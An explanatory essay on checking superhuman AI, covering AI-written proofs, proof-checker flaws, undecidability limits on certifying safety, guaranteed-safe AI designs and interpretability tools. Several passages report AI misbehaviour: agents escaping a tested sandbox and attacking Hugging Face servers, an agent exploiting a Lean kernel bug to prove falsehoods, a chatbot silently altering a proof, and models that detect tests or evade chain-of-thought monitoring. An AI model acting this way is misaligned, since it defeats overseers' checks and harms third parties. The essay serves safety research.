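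Independent review has been patchy. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts related to his speciality and found seven relevant and only one with a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, surveyed 38 families chosen for their famous problems and counted 19 whose main result the initial survey labelled as formalised. He notes that nobody had peer-reviewed any of the manuscripts when he wrote, and that some run to 170 or 200 pages.

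Machines can help review proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, a refereeing tool that runs on frontier AI models and found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own review had missed, though the main conclusions still held. In another case, GPT-6 Pro repaired a faulty proof, and three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found an error that invalidated the proof. So when one AI reviewer, or even several similar ones, finds no errors, that is much weaker evidence than a proof checker's approval.

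### What a proof checker leaves unchecked

The forum post *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI* suggests asking an untrusted superhuman machine mainly for things that are hard to fake, such as proofs. A commenter objected that the machine could exploit a flaw in the checker and that people might write the wrong specification.

Checkers do have flaws. Kang and Kim report that Lean's developers fixed an error in its kernel, the core program that checks each step, after an OpenAI model helped find it. They later fixed three more errors. An OpenAI agent had used one of these to prove a false statement in two different ways. OpenAI built its October collection on a version of Lean released after these fixes. A second, independently written checker would make an undiscovered flaw less dangerous, since a false proof would have to pass both.

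Wrong specifications are probably the more common problem. One October manuscript is about two-dimensional complexes (shapes made by joining points, edges and triangles), but *LeanReviewBench* (2026) points out that its Lean statement doesn't require two dimensions. OpenAI admits this in its documentation. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes an AI system that translates whole research papers into Lean. Every project it produced passed the checker, but when experts compared 494 translated items with the original papers, only 473 matched.

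People make such mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), a team translated theorems from 50 papers into Lean by hand and reviewed the results. AI audits then found mistakes in the translations from 11 papers. They also found that seven other papers had left out assumptions, mostly trivial, without which the theorems were false.

Even if the statement is right, the Lean proof may differ from the proof that people read. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen gave a chatbot an invalid proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the chatbot to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factors without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the result, which showed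 that the statement was true but not that the original proof was valid.

They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. To bound one quantity, the written paper needs control over four extra derivatives (rates of change), while the closest result in the Lean code needs five. The written claim is stronger, so the Lean code doesn't establish it. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a real solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Readers can rely on the Lean version to know whether the theorem is true, provided it is stated correctly there, but they still have to check the written paper if they want to learn from it.

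### What mathematicians lose

An engineer who uses a theorem to design a bridge may need only a certificate that it is true, but mathematicians also read proofs to find methods they can use elsewhere. In one October manuscript, a lemma helps prove a result about circuits with three layers. Xie extracted the lemma and reports using it to prove a result for any fixed number of layers. A bare certificate of the first result would not have given him the lemma.

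*Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) gives an example of how much work people may have to do to get such benefits. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians checked the argument and published a paper that simplified and improved it. Park argues that the proof became knowledge others could build on only because there were people trained to receive it. If fewer people get that training because machines can produce the proofs, fewer will be able to notice when a machine has answered the wrong question.

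Many machine proofs are also hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October texts AI slop. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior mathematician found a paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) measured one possible reason. He compiled 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects and compared them with mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics. People often shorten proofs by proving a repeated piece once and then reusing it. Mathlib's proofs achieve 73% of the shortening available this way, while OpenAI's achieve only 31%. Among proofs that use no automated tools, the figures are 86% and 55%. OpenAI's proofs also contain many intermediate claims that don't help prove the result. These findings fit the complaints, but they don't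 prove that the written papers have the same faults, because Aryal measured only the formal proofs and didn't control for subject.

Unreadable proofs may be a temporary problem, since developers could train machines to write shorter proofs and explain them better. Secrecy is a separate problem, because people can't check or understand a proof they can't see. On 26 October OpenAI also claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe elementary particles, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times reports that the company is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

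### Advice that has no checker

Most of the work people might give a superhuman machine doesn't produce a theorem. Kang and Kim use probabilities to explain the difference. Suppose a machine estimates that a drug has a 70% chance of working. A proof checker can confirm that the number follows from the data and assumptions, but the true probability depends on the world, and no calculation can confirm that the data and assumptions describe the world correctly.

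People can check a forecaster's record instead, but they need many cases. If a machine gives each of 100 independent events a 70% chance, luck alone will typically move the share that happen up or down by about five percentage points. So 100 results are only just enough to distinguish a true probability of 70% from one of 60%. A hospital could collect that many results in a year, but a government deciding whether to sign an arms treaty can't.

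Strategic advice is harder still to check because people see only what happens after they take it. If a machine recommends a treaty and no war follows, there might have been no war without the treaty either. Rivals also react to what a government does, so a policy that worked once may fail the next time. A debate could expose bad arithmetic or a false quotation. But it may end in a dispute over how a foreign leader would behave in a crisis that hasn't happened, which the judge can't look up as they could the one disputed number in the sum of 1,024.

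*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing gets cheaper, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on scarce human time. Early AI products mostly did things people could check in seconds, such as chatting and making images. As machines take on longer tasks, checking becomes the bottleneck.

Suppose a machine writes an engineering report for $10 and an expert charges $800 to check it. If the machine's price falls to $1, a checked report falls only from $810 to $801, while an unchecked one falls from $10 to $1. A firm that skips the check saves almost the whole cost, and if a bridge later collapses, other people bear much of the damage. Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to take that risk. They also warn against using AI to do the checking, because machines with similar training may miss the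 same errors.

Verification ranges from very easy, as with the product of 83 and 97, to very shaky, as with a plan for the next 20 years. Competition could push firms to use machines for both kinds of task, since a plausible plan costs about as little to produce as a correct one, and buyers may not be able to tell them apart until years later.

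## What can be proved about the machine itself

Multiplying 83 by 97 to check a machine's answer confirms only that answer. People who let a superhuman machine run a power grid would want to know that it will never cause a blackout. Nobody can establish that by checking answers one at a time, because the claim covers every situation the machine could face.

### "There is one" and "there are none"

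Kang and Kim explain the difference with two classes of statements from mathematical logic. Both classes are defined using a check that always finishes, such as testing whether a list of lines is a valid proof, or whether a program obeys some rule for its first thousand steps. A Σ1 ("sigma one") statement is true if at least one thing passes the check, and a Π1 ("pi one") statement is true if everything does.

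"This theorem has a proof" is Σ1, and one valid proof settles it. "This program never does harm" is Π1. Let Viol(P, x, s) mean that program P, given input x, breaks the rule within s steps. Then P is safe if

Viol(P, x, s) is false for every x and every s

One input that makes P break the rule proves that P is unsafe, but even a million passed tests cannot prove that it is safe, because the next input might fail. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1970 that testing shows the presence of bugs but never their absence.

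*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that goes through the even numbers above 2, looking for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that no such number exists, and nobody has proved or disproved it. The program is safe if and only if he was right. It passed tests of up to a million steps, but certifying it as safe would require proving the conjecture.

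Passing tests can be weak evidence that a system is secure. In July 2026, OpenAI was running AI agents on hacking exercises inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that it had tested and validated. The agents combined several unknown flaws to escape, then attacked the company Hugging Face and ran code on dozens of servers there. The tests had supported the Π1 statement that no way out existed, but the agents found a counterexample.

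Confirming that a program will do something can be even harder than confirming that it won't. Pérez-Acle considers a program that must eventually answer every customer. Watching the program can't confirm that it meets this requirement, because the next customer may wait forever, or that it fails, because a customer who has waited a year may get an answer tomorrow. A deadline helps, since "every customer gets an answer within an hour" is Π1 again. Designers can't avoid requiring a machine to do something, because a machine that does nothing would satisfy a requirement never to do harm.

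### No general test for harm

No program can work out in every case whether a machine is harmful from its code alone. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide in every case whether another program will halt. Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to properties that depend on what a program does rather than how it is written. Under Rice's theorem, if some programs have such a property and others don't, no program can decide correctly in every case which ones have it.

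*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to superhuman machines. It considers a test that could tell, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm people. For any program T, one can write a longer program that runs T in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful. The longer program does harm exactly when T stops, so the test would also reveal whether T stops. Turing proved that no test can do this for every program.

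Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program. They conclude that no general procedure can contain such a machine, and that in practice people will have to accept a small rate of error.

Kang and Kim prove that even a very capable AI can't get round this by guessing where the flaws are. They consider a guesser that proposes possible flaws in a program and a checker that tries each one. After a set number of failures, the pair stops and reports that the program has no flaw. They prove that, whatever computable rule sets that number, the pair will be wrong about infinitely many programs.

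Suppose the pair was wrong about only 50 programs. Somebody could put those 50 in a table with the correct answers and write a new program that checks the table first and otherwise relies on the pair. The new program would sort every program correctly into safe and unsafe, which is impossible. The same argument works for any finite number. The only assumption about the guesser is that it is a program that always produces its next guess, so the argument holds even if the guesser has learned from every flaw anyone has ever found.

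Even so, a better guesser finds more flaws in the same time, so if it finds none, that is better evidence of safety. Kang and Kim count a statement as assured only if somebody has a proof of it. That is the right standard for a guarantee, but people often have to decide on weaker evidence.

### Choosing programs that people can prove safe

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, argues that Rice's theorem applies to arbitrary programs, which nobody needs to deploy. It compares the situation to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but people can still prove Pythagoras's theorem. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Engineers can also write larger programs so that their properties are easier to prove.

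Alfonseca and colleagues use the busy beaver problem to show how hard containment is, but it has since become a good example for CSER's side. Among the Turing machines with a given number of states that eventually stop, a busy beaver is one that writes the most symbols on a blank tape. No general method can identify busy beavers. A 2016 version of their paper reported that the best known five-state machine wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and that it was unknown whether about 40 others would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the remaining cases and proved, using the proof checker Coq, that the old record holder was the busy beaver.

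People have proved, for each five-state machine, whether it ever stops, even though they had no general method. They have made much less progress with six-state machines. Nobody knows how to prove whether one of them, nicknamed Antihydra, ever stops, and the question resembles a famous unsolved problem in number theory. Even a tiny program can be too hard to prove things about if nobody designed it to make proofs possible.

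Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the reply about particular programs. They argue that restricted programs would be no use against problems like epidemics and poverty, because a superintelligent machine must use a general programming language and take the state of the world as input. CSER answers that designers could build even a very capable machine so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs. Similarly, people can follow any program with pencil and paper, but they have reasons for choosing the ones they follow.

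AlphaZero plays only legal moves, whatever its network computes. Similarly, a machine could run any program internally and still have provable limits on what it can do to the outside world. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (de Melo et al., 2024) proposes building the whole machine from proven operations, with an architecture that guarantees it will stop.

A proof can cover infinitely many situations without checking each one. Suppose a superhuman machine decides how much of a drug a patient gets, but a short hand-written program controls the pump. The program keeps a running total of the drug delivered, starting at zero. When the machine requests a dose, the program delivers it only if the new total would be at most 10 units.

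The total is at most 10 at the start. Each later step either leaves it unchanged or raises it to a number that the program has just checked is at most 10. So the total never exceeds 10, whatever the machine requests and however long it runs. Kang and Kim call such a property an invariant, meaning that it holds at the start, every step preserves it, and it rules out a violation. The proof is entirely about the pump's program, so people can follow it without understanding the superhuman machine.

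### Finite machines

Turing's theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so in principle somebody could check them all. But 1,000 bits allow around 10³⁰¹ states, and real computers have billions of bits. Kang and Kim conclude that for anyone defending a system, finitely many states are as bad as infinitely many.

Limiting a program's running time doesn't help much either. Pérez-Acle proves that a time limit makes every rule checkable, but that a checker that is always right must run for nearly the whole limit on some programs, so checking those programs takes about as long as running them.

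Such hard cases seem to be rare. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty comes mainly from programs built to defeat the checker. This is less reassuring for a superhuman machine than for ordinary software, because the machine might search for rare flaws, as the agents in OpenAI's sandbox did.

### Recent limit theorems

Several papers since 2025 claim new limits on proving that AI is safe. Most depend on unusually strict definitions.

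*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no system can be accurate, trusted and able to reason at human level all at once. The system may answer "don't know", and it is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. A group of people trust it if they all assume that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving that problem too.

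In its simplest form, their proof uses the same trick as Charlesworth's. A program G queries the system about whether G always stops, runs forever if the answer is "yes", and otherwise stops at once. An accurate system can't answer "yes", so G does stop. Anyone who trusts the system can use this argument to prove that G stops, but the system can never give that answer.

The result also applies to a system that checks whether other programs enter harmful states, provided that the system always finishes and isn't harmful itself. For each such system, there is a harmless program that it can't approve, although people who trust the system can prove that the program is harmless. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version for systems that give probabilities, even if those probabilities only have to be accurate to within 0.25.

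Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem is correct, but it shows less than the paper's title suggests. The people can solve the problem only because they assume that the system is accurate. People also fail on problems that refer to themselves. Suppose a program takes Alice's prediction of whether it will stop and then does the opposite. Alice could never correctly say that it stops, though her friends could, so by a similar standard she would fail to reason at human level. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that a system could fail on such cases and still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They add that once an AI can do general work, problems that refer to the AI itself may not be so far-fetched.

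Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, writes x for a record of one interaction: an input, the system's output and the policy it should follow. P(x) says that the output complies with the policy, and K(x) is the record's Kolmogorov complexity. A verifier is a formal theory that proves only true statements and whose proofs a program can list. Hasan proves that for any such theory and all large enough n, the theory can't prove any statement of the form

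P(x) and K(x) > n

His inference that no verifier can certify all compliant records above some level of complexity doesn't follow. The only obstacle is proving K(x) > n, which no theory can do for large n even if P(x) is left out, and a verifier only has to prove P(x). For example, if the policy sets a speed limit of 50 and the input is a million random bits from a camera, the record is extremely complex, but the verifier only has to compare one number with 50.

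In *The Alignment Trap* (2025), Jasper Yao defines a policy as a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and calls it safe only if no input produces a harmful output. He assumes that a capable system can produce any pattern of yes-or-no answers on a large set of inputs. He then argues that checking whether a policy is safe is coNP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in the class coNP. In this class, the counterpart of NP, every "no" answer has evidence that can be checked quickly. Here, the evidence that a policy is not safe is an input that produces a harmful output.

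If P ≠ NP, no fast method works for all policies. This result is a reasonable finite counterpart to the Π1 problem, but it is also a claim about the worst case. Yao makes the stronger claim that safe machine learning is a logical contradiction, because a machine could learn a rule only from examples covering every context. But learning is meant to generalise beyond the examples, and designers can impose some rules from outside, as AlphaZero's designers did with legal moves.

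Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, states the limit more carefully. For highly expressive AI systems, no algorithm can reject every unsafe system, approve every safe one, and do so in a reasonable time. He extends this to finite hardware with Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether it holds in all finite structures. That result covers the infinite range of possible finite machines, so it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular one.

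A certifier that rejects everything it can't prove safe will reject some good machines, but it won't approve a bad one. Pérez-Acle similarly proves that a gatekeeper can sometimes use a checkable list that contains everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, even if it can't sort all the programs in between. Nearly all these theorems rule out a perfect method for judging every possible machine, but people who want to build a superhuman machine need only one design that passes.

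### The cost of proof

Proving that even one program is safe can take a great deal of work. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system's small core, or kernel, which controls what other programs may do with the computer's memory and devices. In 2009 its developers reported a formal proof that the code meets its specification. The proof had about 200,000 lines, or about 23 for each of the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C code.

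Designing and writing the kernel took about two person-years. The proof took about 20, including work on tools and libraries that others could reuse. The developers expected a similar proof for another kernel to take about six. At the original rate, a proof for a program of ten million lines would take about 23,000 person-years.

AI has made small proofs much easier. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Leo Yao (2026) asked language models to write code that met each of 423 specifications in Lean, and to prove that it did. An agent making up to 50 calls to GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of them. Yao concludes that researchers need harder benchmarks based on modern code, and notes that verified code remains too expensive for most software that companies use.

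In the benchmark, the agent gets a finished specification for each small task. The seL4 team also had to write a specification for a whole kernel and find invariants that held across all its parts. So Yao's result is good evidence that small proofs have become easy to produce, but it doesn't show how much less work a proof like seL4's would now take.

Theory gives good reason to expect further progress. Although "this program is safe" is a Π1 statement, "this program has a safety proof" is Σ1, with the proof as its witness. An untrusted superhuman machine could therefore write the safety proof for a program that controls it, and people would only need to run a proof checker and read the specification.

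The search for a proof could still fail. An unsafe program has no valid safety proof in a consistent theory, and whichever theory people choose, some safe programs have no proof in it. Kang and Kim therefore recommend planning for a safety proof from the start when designing systems that include AI agents, instead of building the systems first and trying to prove them safe afterwards.

### Guaranteed safe AI

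The pump's program only has to track one number. A machine that runs a power grid affects generators, weather-dependent wind farms and millions of customers, so a proof about its code alone can't show that the power will stay on. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general approach with three parts.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the machine's surroundings respond to its actions. The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier produces a guarantee that the machine satisfies the specification according to the world model. The guarantee must be quantitative but need not be absolute; for instance, it could put an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

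For a power grid, the world model might describe how electricity flows through each line after a switch opens. The specification might require that no line ever carry more than its rated load. The verifier would then have to show that every command the machine could issue keeps all lines within their limits.

The world model can leave out whatever is irrelevant to the specification, and its assumptions about the rest can be deliberately pessimistic. If a wind farm produces between 40 and 60 megawatts in practice, a model that allows anything from 30 to 70 covers every output that will occur. A proof based on the wider range is harder to find but safer to rely on.

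Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) adopted this approach in 2024 for a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. It planned to use world models and proofs to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check other AI systems before they acted in settings like power grids. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) found that no existing technique gave quantitative guarantees about the safety of advanced general-purpose AI.

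Writing accurate world models by hand may be impossible for anything as complicated as a hospital or an economy. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) suggests that agents should learn their own, in a form a verifier can analyse. It cites research in which agents learned world models with a measurable "abstraction error", the gap between a simplified model and the thing it describes. But people can measure this gap only where they have data, and a superhuman machine might create situations nobody has seen before.

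Errors in the world model limit what any guarantee is worth:

chance of a violation ≤ chance of a violation if the model is right + chance that the model is wrong

Suppose a verifier proves that, according to the model, the chance of a blackout is at most one in a million. If engineers think there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters, they can only conclude that the chance of a blackout is at most about 1%. A better proof would hardly change this number, so they should work on the model instead.

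### What a safety proof leaves unproved

Kang and Kim identify four conditions that a safety proof relies on but can't establish. Each corresponds to a different way the pump from earlier could fail.

| The proof relies on | How the patient could still come to harm |
|---|---|
| A checker that accepts only valid proofs | A bug in the checker lets a false proof through |
| Consistent axioms | The axioms contradict each other, so they prove anything |
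| A specification that says what people meant | Ten units is too much for a child |
| A model that matches the real system | The running total returns to zero after a power cut |

The axioms of the theory used for a safety proof are the smallest worry. If a program breaks its safety rule on some input, it does so after a finite number of steps, and those steps can be written out as a proof in the theory that the program is unsafe. If the theory also proved the program safe, it would be inconsistent. A consistent theory therefore never proves an unsafe program safe. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, but mathematicians have relied on the standard theories for about a century. Bugs in proof checkers, such as those in Lean, are a more practical concern.

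A mismatch between the model and the real system is much harder to rule out. OpenAI's sandbox included a registry from which the agents could fetch software packages, and the company's tests assumed it could do only that. The agents found that they could also make it send requests to other servers. Kang and Kim point out that a safety proof based on the same assumption would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.

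A more thorough model could have included those requests, but the same thing could happen with any channel nobody thought of. The guarantee holds only if the model includes everything the real system can do. No calculation can establish that, because it is a fact about the world. People have to compare the model with the real system, and a superhuman machine might know that system better than they do.

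The other serious problem is the specification. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues treats harm as a single labelled operation, HarmHumans(), which a program either runs or doesn't. Real machines have no such operation. They send messages, move money and order materials, and whether a message, for example, harms somebody depends on who receives it and what they do with it. Even a perfect verifier would be useless until somebody wrote down which outcomes count as harm.

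For now, people can write narrower specifications, such as never exceeding a dose or never sending data outside a building. These can prevent particular disasters, but a machine can obey all of them and still do a great deal of damage. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Pérez-Acle notes that the part about inaction creates a duty to act, which is harder to certify than a prohibition. The proof about the pump rules out an overdose, but the machine could still withhold a drug the patient needs to survive.

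## How much of a machine's inner workings can be read

People would have to read some of a superhuman machine's calculations to find out in advance whether it will withhold a drug, and why. Researchers can already read the calculations in parts of large trained networks, and some have tried to build networks that are easier to read.

### Finding features

A language model takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It calculates these probabilities in a series of stages called layers, each made up of many units called neurons. A typical neuron responds to many unrelated things, so trying to understand the network one neuron at a time mostly fails. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

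Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed a way round this, described in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They trained a second, much larger set of units, called features, to do the same job as the original neurons. Training reduces the error ‖y − ŷ‖², where y is the neurons' output and ŷ is the features' approximation of it. It also reduces a penalty that grows as more features become active. The largest run had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active on any one token.

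Many features respond to something a person can name, such as the word "digital" or a number ending in 6. Researchers name a feature mainly by looking at passages that activate it.

Replacing the neurons with the features produces a "replacement model". On varied prompts, excluding the easiest cases, the best replacement for a small 18-layer model produced the same next token as the original about half the time. To study a particular prompt, the team therefore adds a correction wherever the two models differ. The corrected version matches the original's output exactly on that prompt, but nobody can interpret the corrections.

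### Linking features and testing the links

On a single prompt, a feature contributes its activity times the connection's weight to each feature it connects to, and the sum of the contributions a feature receives determines how active it is. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows running from the words of the prompt, through the features, to the answer.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. The team deletes the features and arrows that matter least, which typically removes 90% of the features and loses about 20% of the explanation. Hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows often remain, so researchers group similar features by hand.

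The graph describes the replacement model, so it's only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, researchers suppress or strengthen some features in the original network and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight 2024 model. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the team suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorised a sentence about Dallas and Austin, swapping these features should not have had this effect.

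### How a language model adds 36 and 59

People learn at school to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1, but Haiku adds differently. One path in its graph estimates the size of the sum, with features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" leading to a feature for "the sum is near 92". Another path uses only the last digits, with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 leading to a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

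Neither path gives the answer alone, but together they can. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the first path narrowed the sum to the range from 88 to 97, for instance, the last digit would show that it is 95.

Between the inputs and the sum, the graph contains "lookup table" features, which respond to combinations such as 6 and 9. Ameisen and colleagues show why the network needs a step like this. Suppose a single feature had to detect that two numbers add up to 5, using one contribution f from the first number and another, g, from the second. It should respond to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but not to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. However,

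[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)]

If both totals on the left are above the feature's threshold, at least one total on the right must be too, so the feature will also respond to a wrong sum. The network has to detect particular combinations first and then group those with the same result.

When the team suppressed the features for "ends in 6", Haiku answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and the last digit was 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. Suppressing "ends in 9" should then have produced 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. The tests are therefore better evidence for two separate paths than for any exact account of how the model computes the digits.

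The same lookup feature also appeared in ordinary text. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped Haiku predict the year 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, Haiku predicted 1998 instead.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which doesn't match the graph. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition separately. So a machine's account of its own methods can be wrong even if the machine has no tendency to deceive.

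Addition is an unusually easy case because there are only 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, so researchers can plot how a feature responds to all of them. Earlier, when they used only examples from ordinary text, they made numerous mistakes, such as concluding that a feature for "6 + 9" represented "the sum ends in 5". There is no comparable complete set of examples for a concept like "harmful request".

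### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even those explain only a small fraction of what the network was doing.

One large gap is attention, the part of a Transformer that determines which earlier words to draw on. The method copies the original model's attention without explaining it. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed it selecting option B but not how it identified B as correct. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, have since added attention to the graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* describes a method that traces attention without a replacement model.

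The uninterpretable corrections also leave gaps in the explanation. Haiku refused a request for malicious software even though the team had disguised the request with scrambled spelling. The team couldn't trace why, because the graph showed almost nothing but corrections at the scrambled words. This is a serious weakness for safety, since people will most want explanations when a machine faces something unusual.

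Sometimes a model behaves as it does because a feature stayed inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. To explain why Haiku invented a fact, researchers need to know why those features were inactive, but the graphs show only active features unless they already suspect which inactive ones to include.

### Turning internal numbers into words

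Attribution graphs take a lot of work for each prompt. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced a more direct tool, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens translates a network's internal numbers into a list of words.

Let h(ℓ, t) be the list of internal numbers at layer ℓ and token t. A slight change to this list alters the final layer's numbers at that token and later ones, which determine what the model writes. The team measured these effects in 1,000 texts and averaged them:

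J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ at or after t

Multiplying a list of the model's internal numbers by J(ℓ) and then applying the model's last step gives a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the numbers tend to make the model output, now or later. J(ℓ) is averaged over many texts to remove effects peculiar to a single text.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed the words "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests it showed "fake" or "fictional", which suggests that the model had detected that it was in a test. When the team removed those internal signals, the model sometimes behaved worse, so the test alone had made the model look safer than it was.

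The team also suppressed every signal that the lens could pick out. The model still wrote fluently, but it struggled with complex reasoning. This is good evidence that the lens shows something the model uses when it reasons. But Anthropic says that most of what a language model does, including recalling simple facts and using correct grammar, doesn't involve these signals.

The lens mostly produces noise in the first third of the layers, and in its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. The single-token limit could matter a great deal for a superhuman machine, whose most original ideas might have no name in any human language.

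### Reading what a model writes before it answers

Many recent models write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. People can read this without special tools. A standard Transformer does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so on a hard problem it has to write down intermediate results and use them later, which makes the text part of the calculation. Haiku's story about carrying the 1 was not part of its calculation, because it came after the answer.

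An observer who reads a model's written reasoning may notice a harmful plan before the model carries it out. But the model can do an easy task without writing anything useful to the observer, and it may learn to leave out what the observer is looking for. According to Gizmodo, a 2025 paper coauthored by several OpenAI researchers described written reasoning as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported the encouraging finding that reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought.

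In September, however, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the written reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less useful for monitoring than that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra controls its written reasoning better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring in tests, it sometimes succeeded.

These results come largely from tests in which Astra was told to evade. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI also found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and infers that the problem may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Still, the company concludes that it needs ways of auditing models beyond reading what they write. With a superhuman machine, the problem could extend to more tasks, because a task that needs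 long reasoning from today's models might need very little from a better one.

### Networks designed to be readable

Researchers can also try to train a network that is readable from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 was left, so each neuron had few connections and the network could not easily spread a concept over many neurons.

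The team trained these networks on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. In one task, the network has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention step then finds the position the first neuron marked and copies the second neuron's value from it. The mechanism has 12 parts and 9 connections. The network could still do the task when the team froze everything else at its average values, but it did badly when they disabled these parts.

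Another network had to close the right number of brackets at the end of a list. It estimated nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. This works for short lists, but the average shrinks as the text grows, so two opening brackets give 0.2 over 10 tokens and only 0.02 over 100. The researchers predicted that the network would make mistakes on long lists, and it did, as did ordinary networks of similar ability. An explanation that predicts a failure nobody had seen is much more convincing than one that only fits known behaviour.

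The mechanisms for these tasks were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well. But setting more weights to zero to make a network of a given total size more readable also makes it worse at predicting text. A larger network can be both more capable and more readable, but the team had trouble keeping networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training also wastes computation, because the procedure calculates an adjustment for every weight, including those it then sets to zero. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a network with 10 million nonzero weights has 10 billion weights to adjust.

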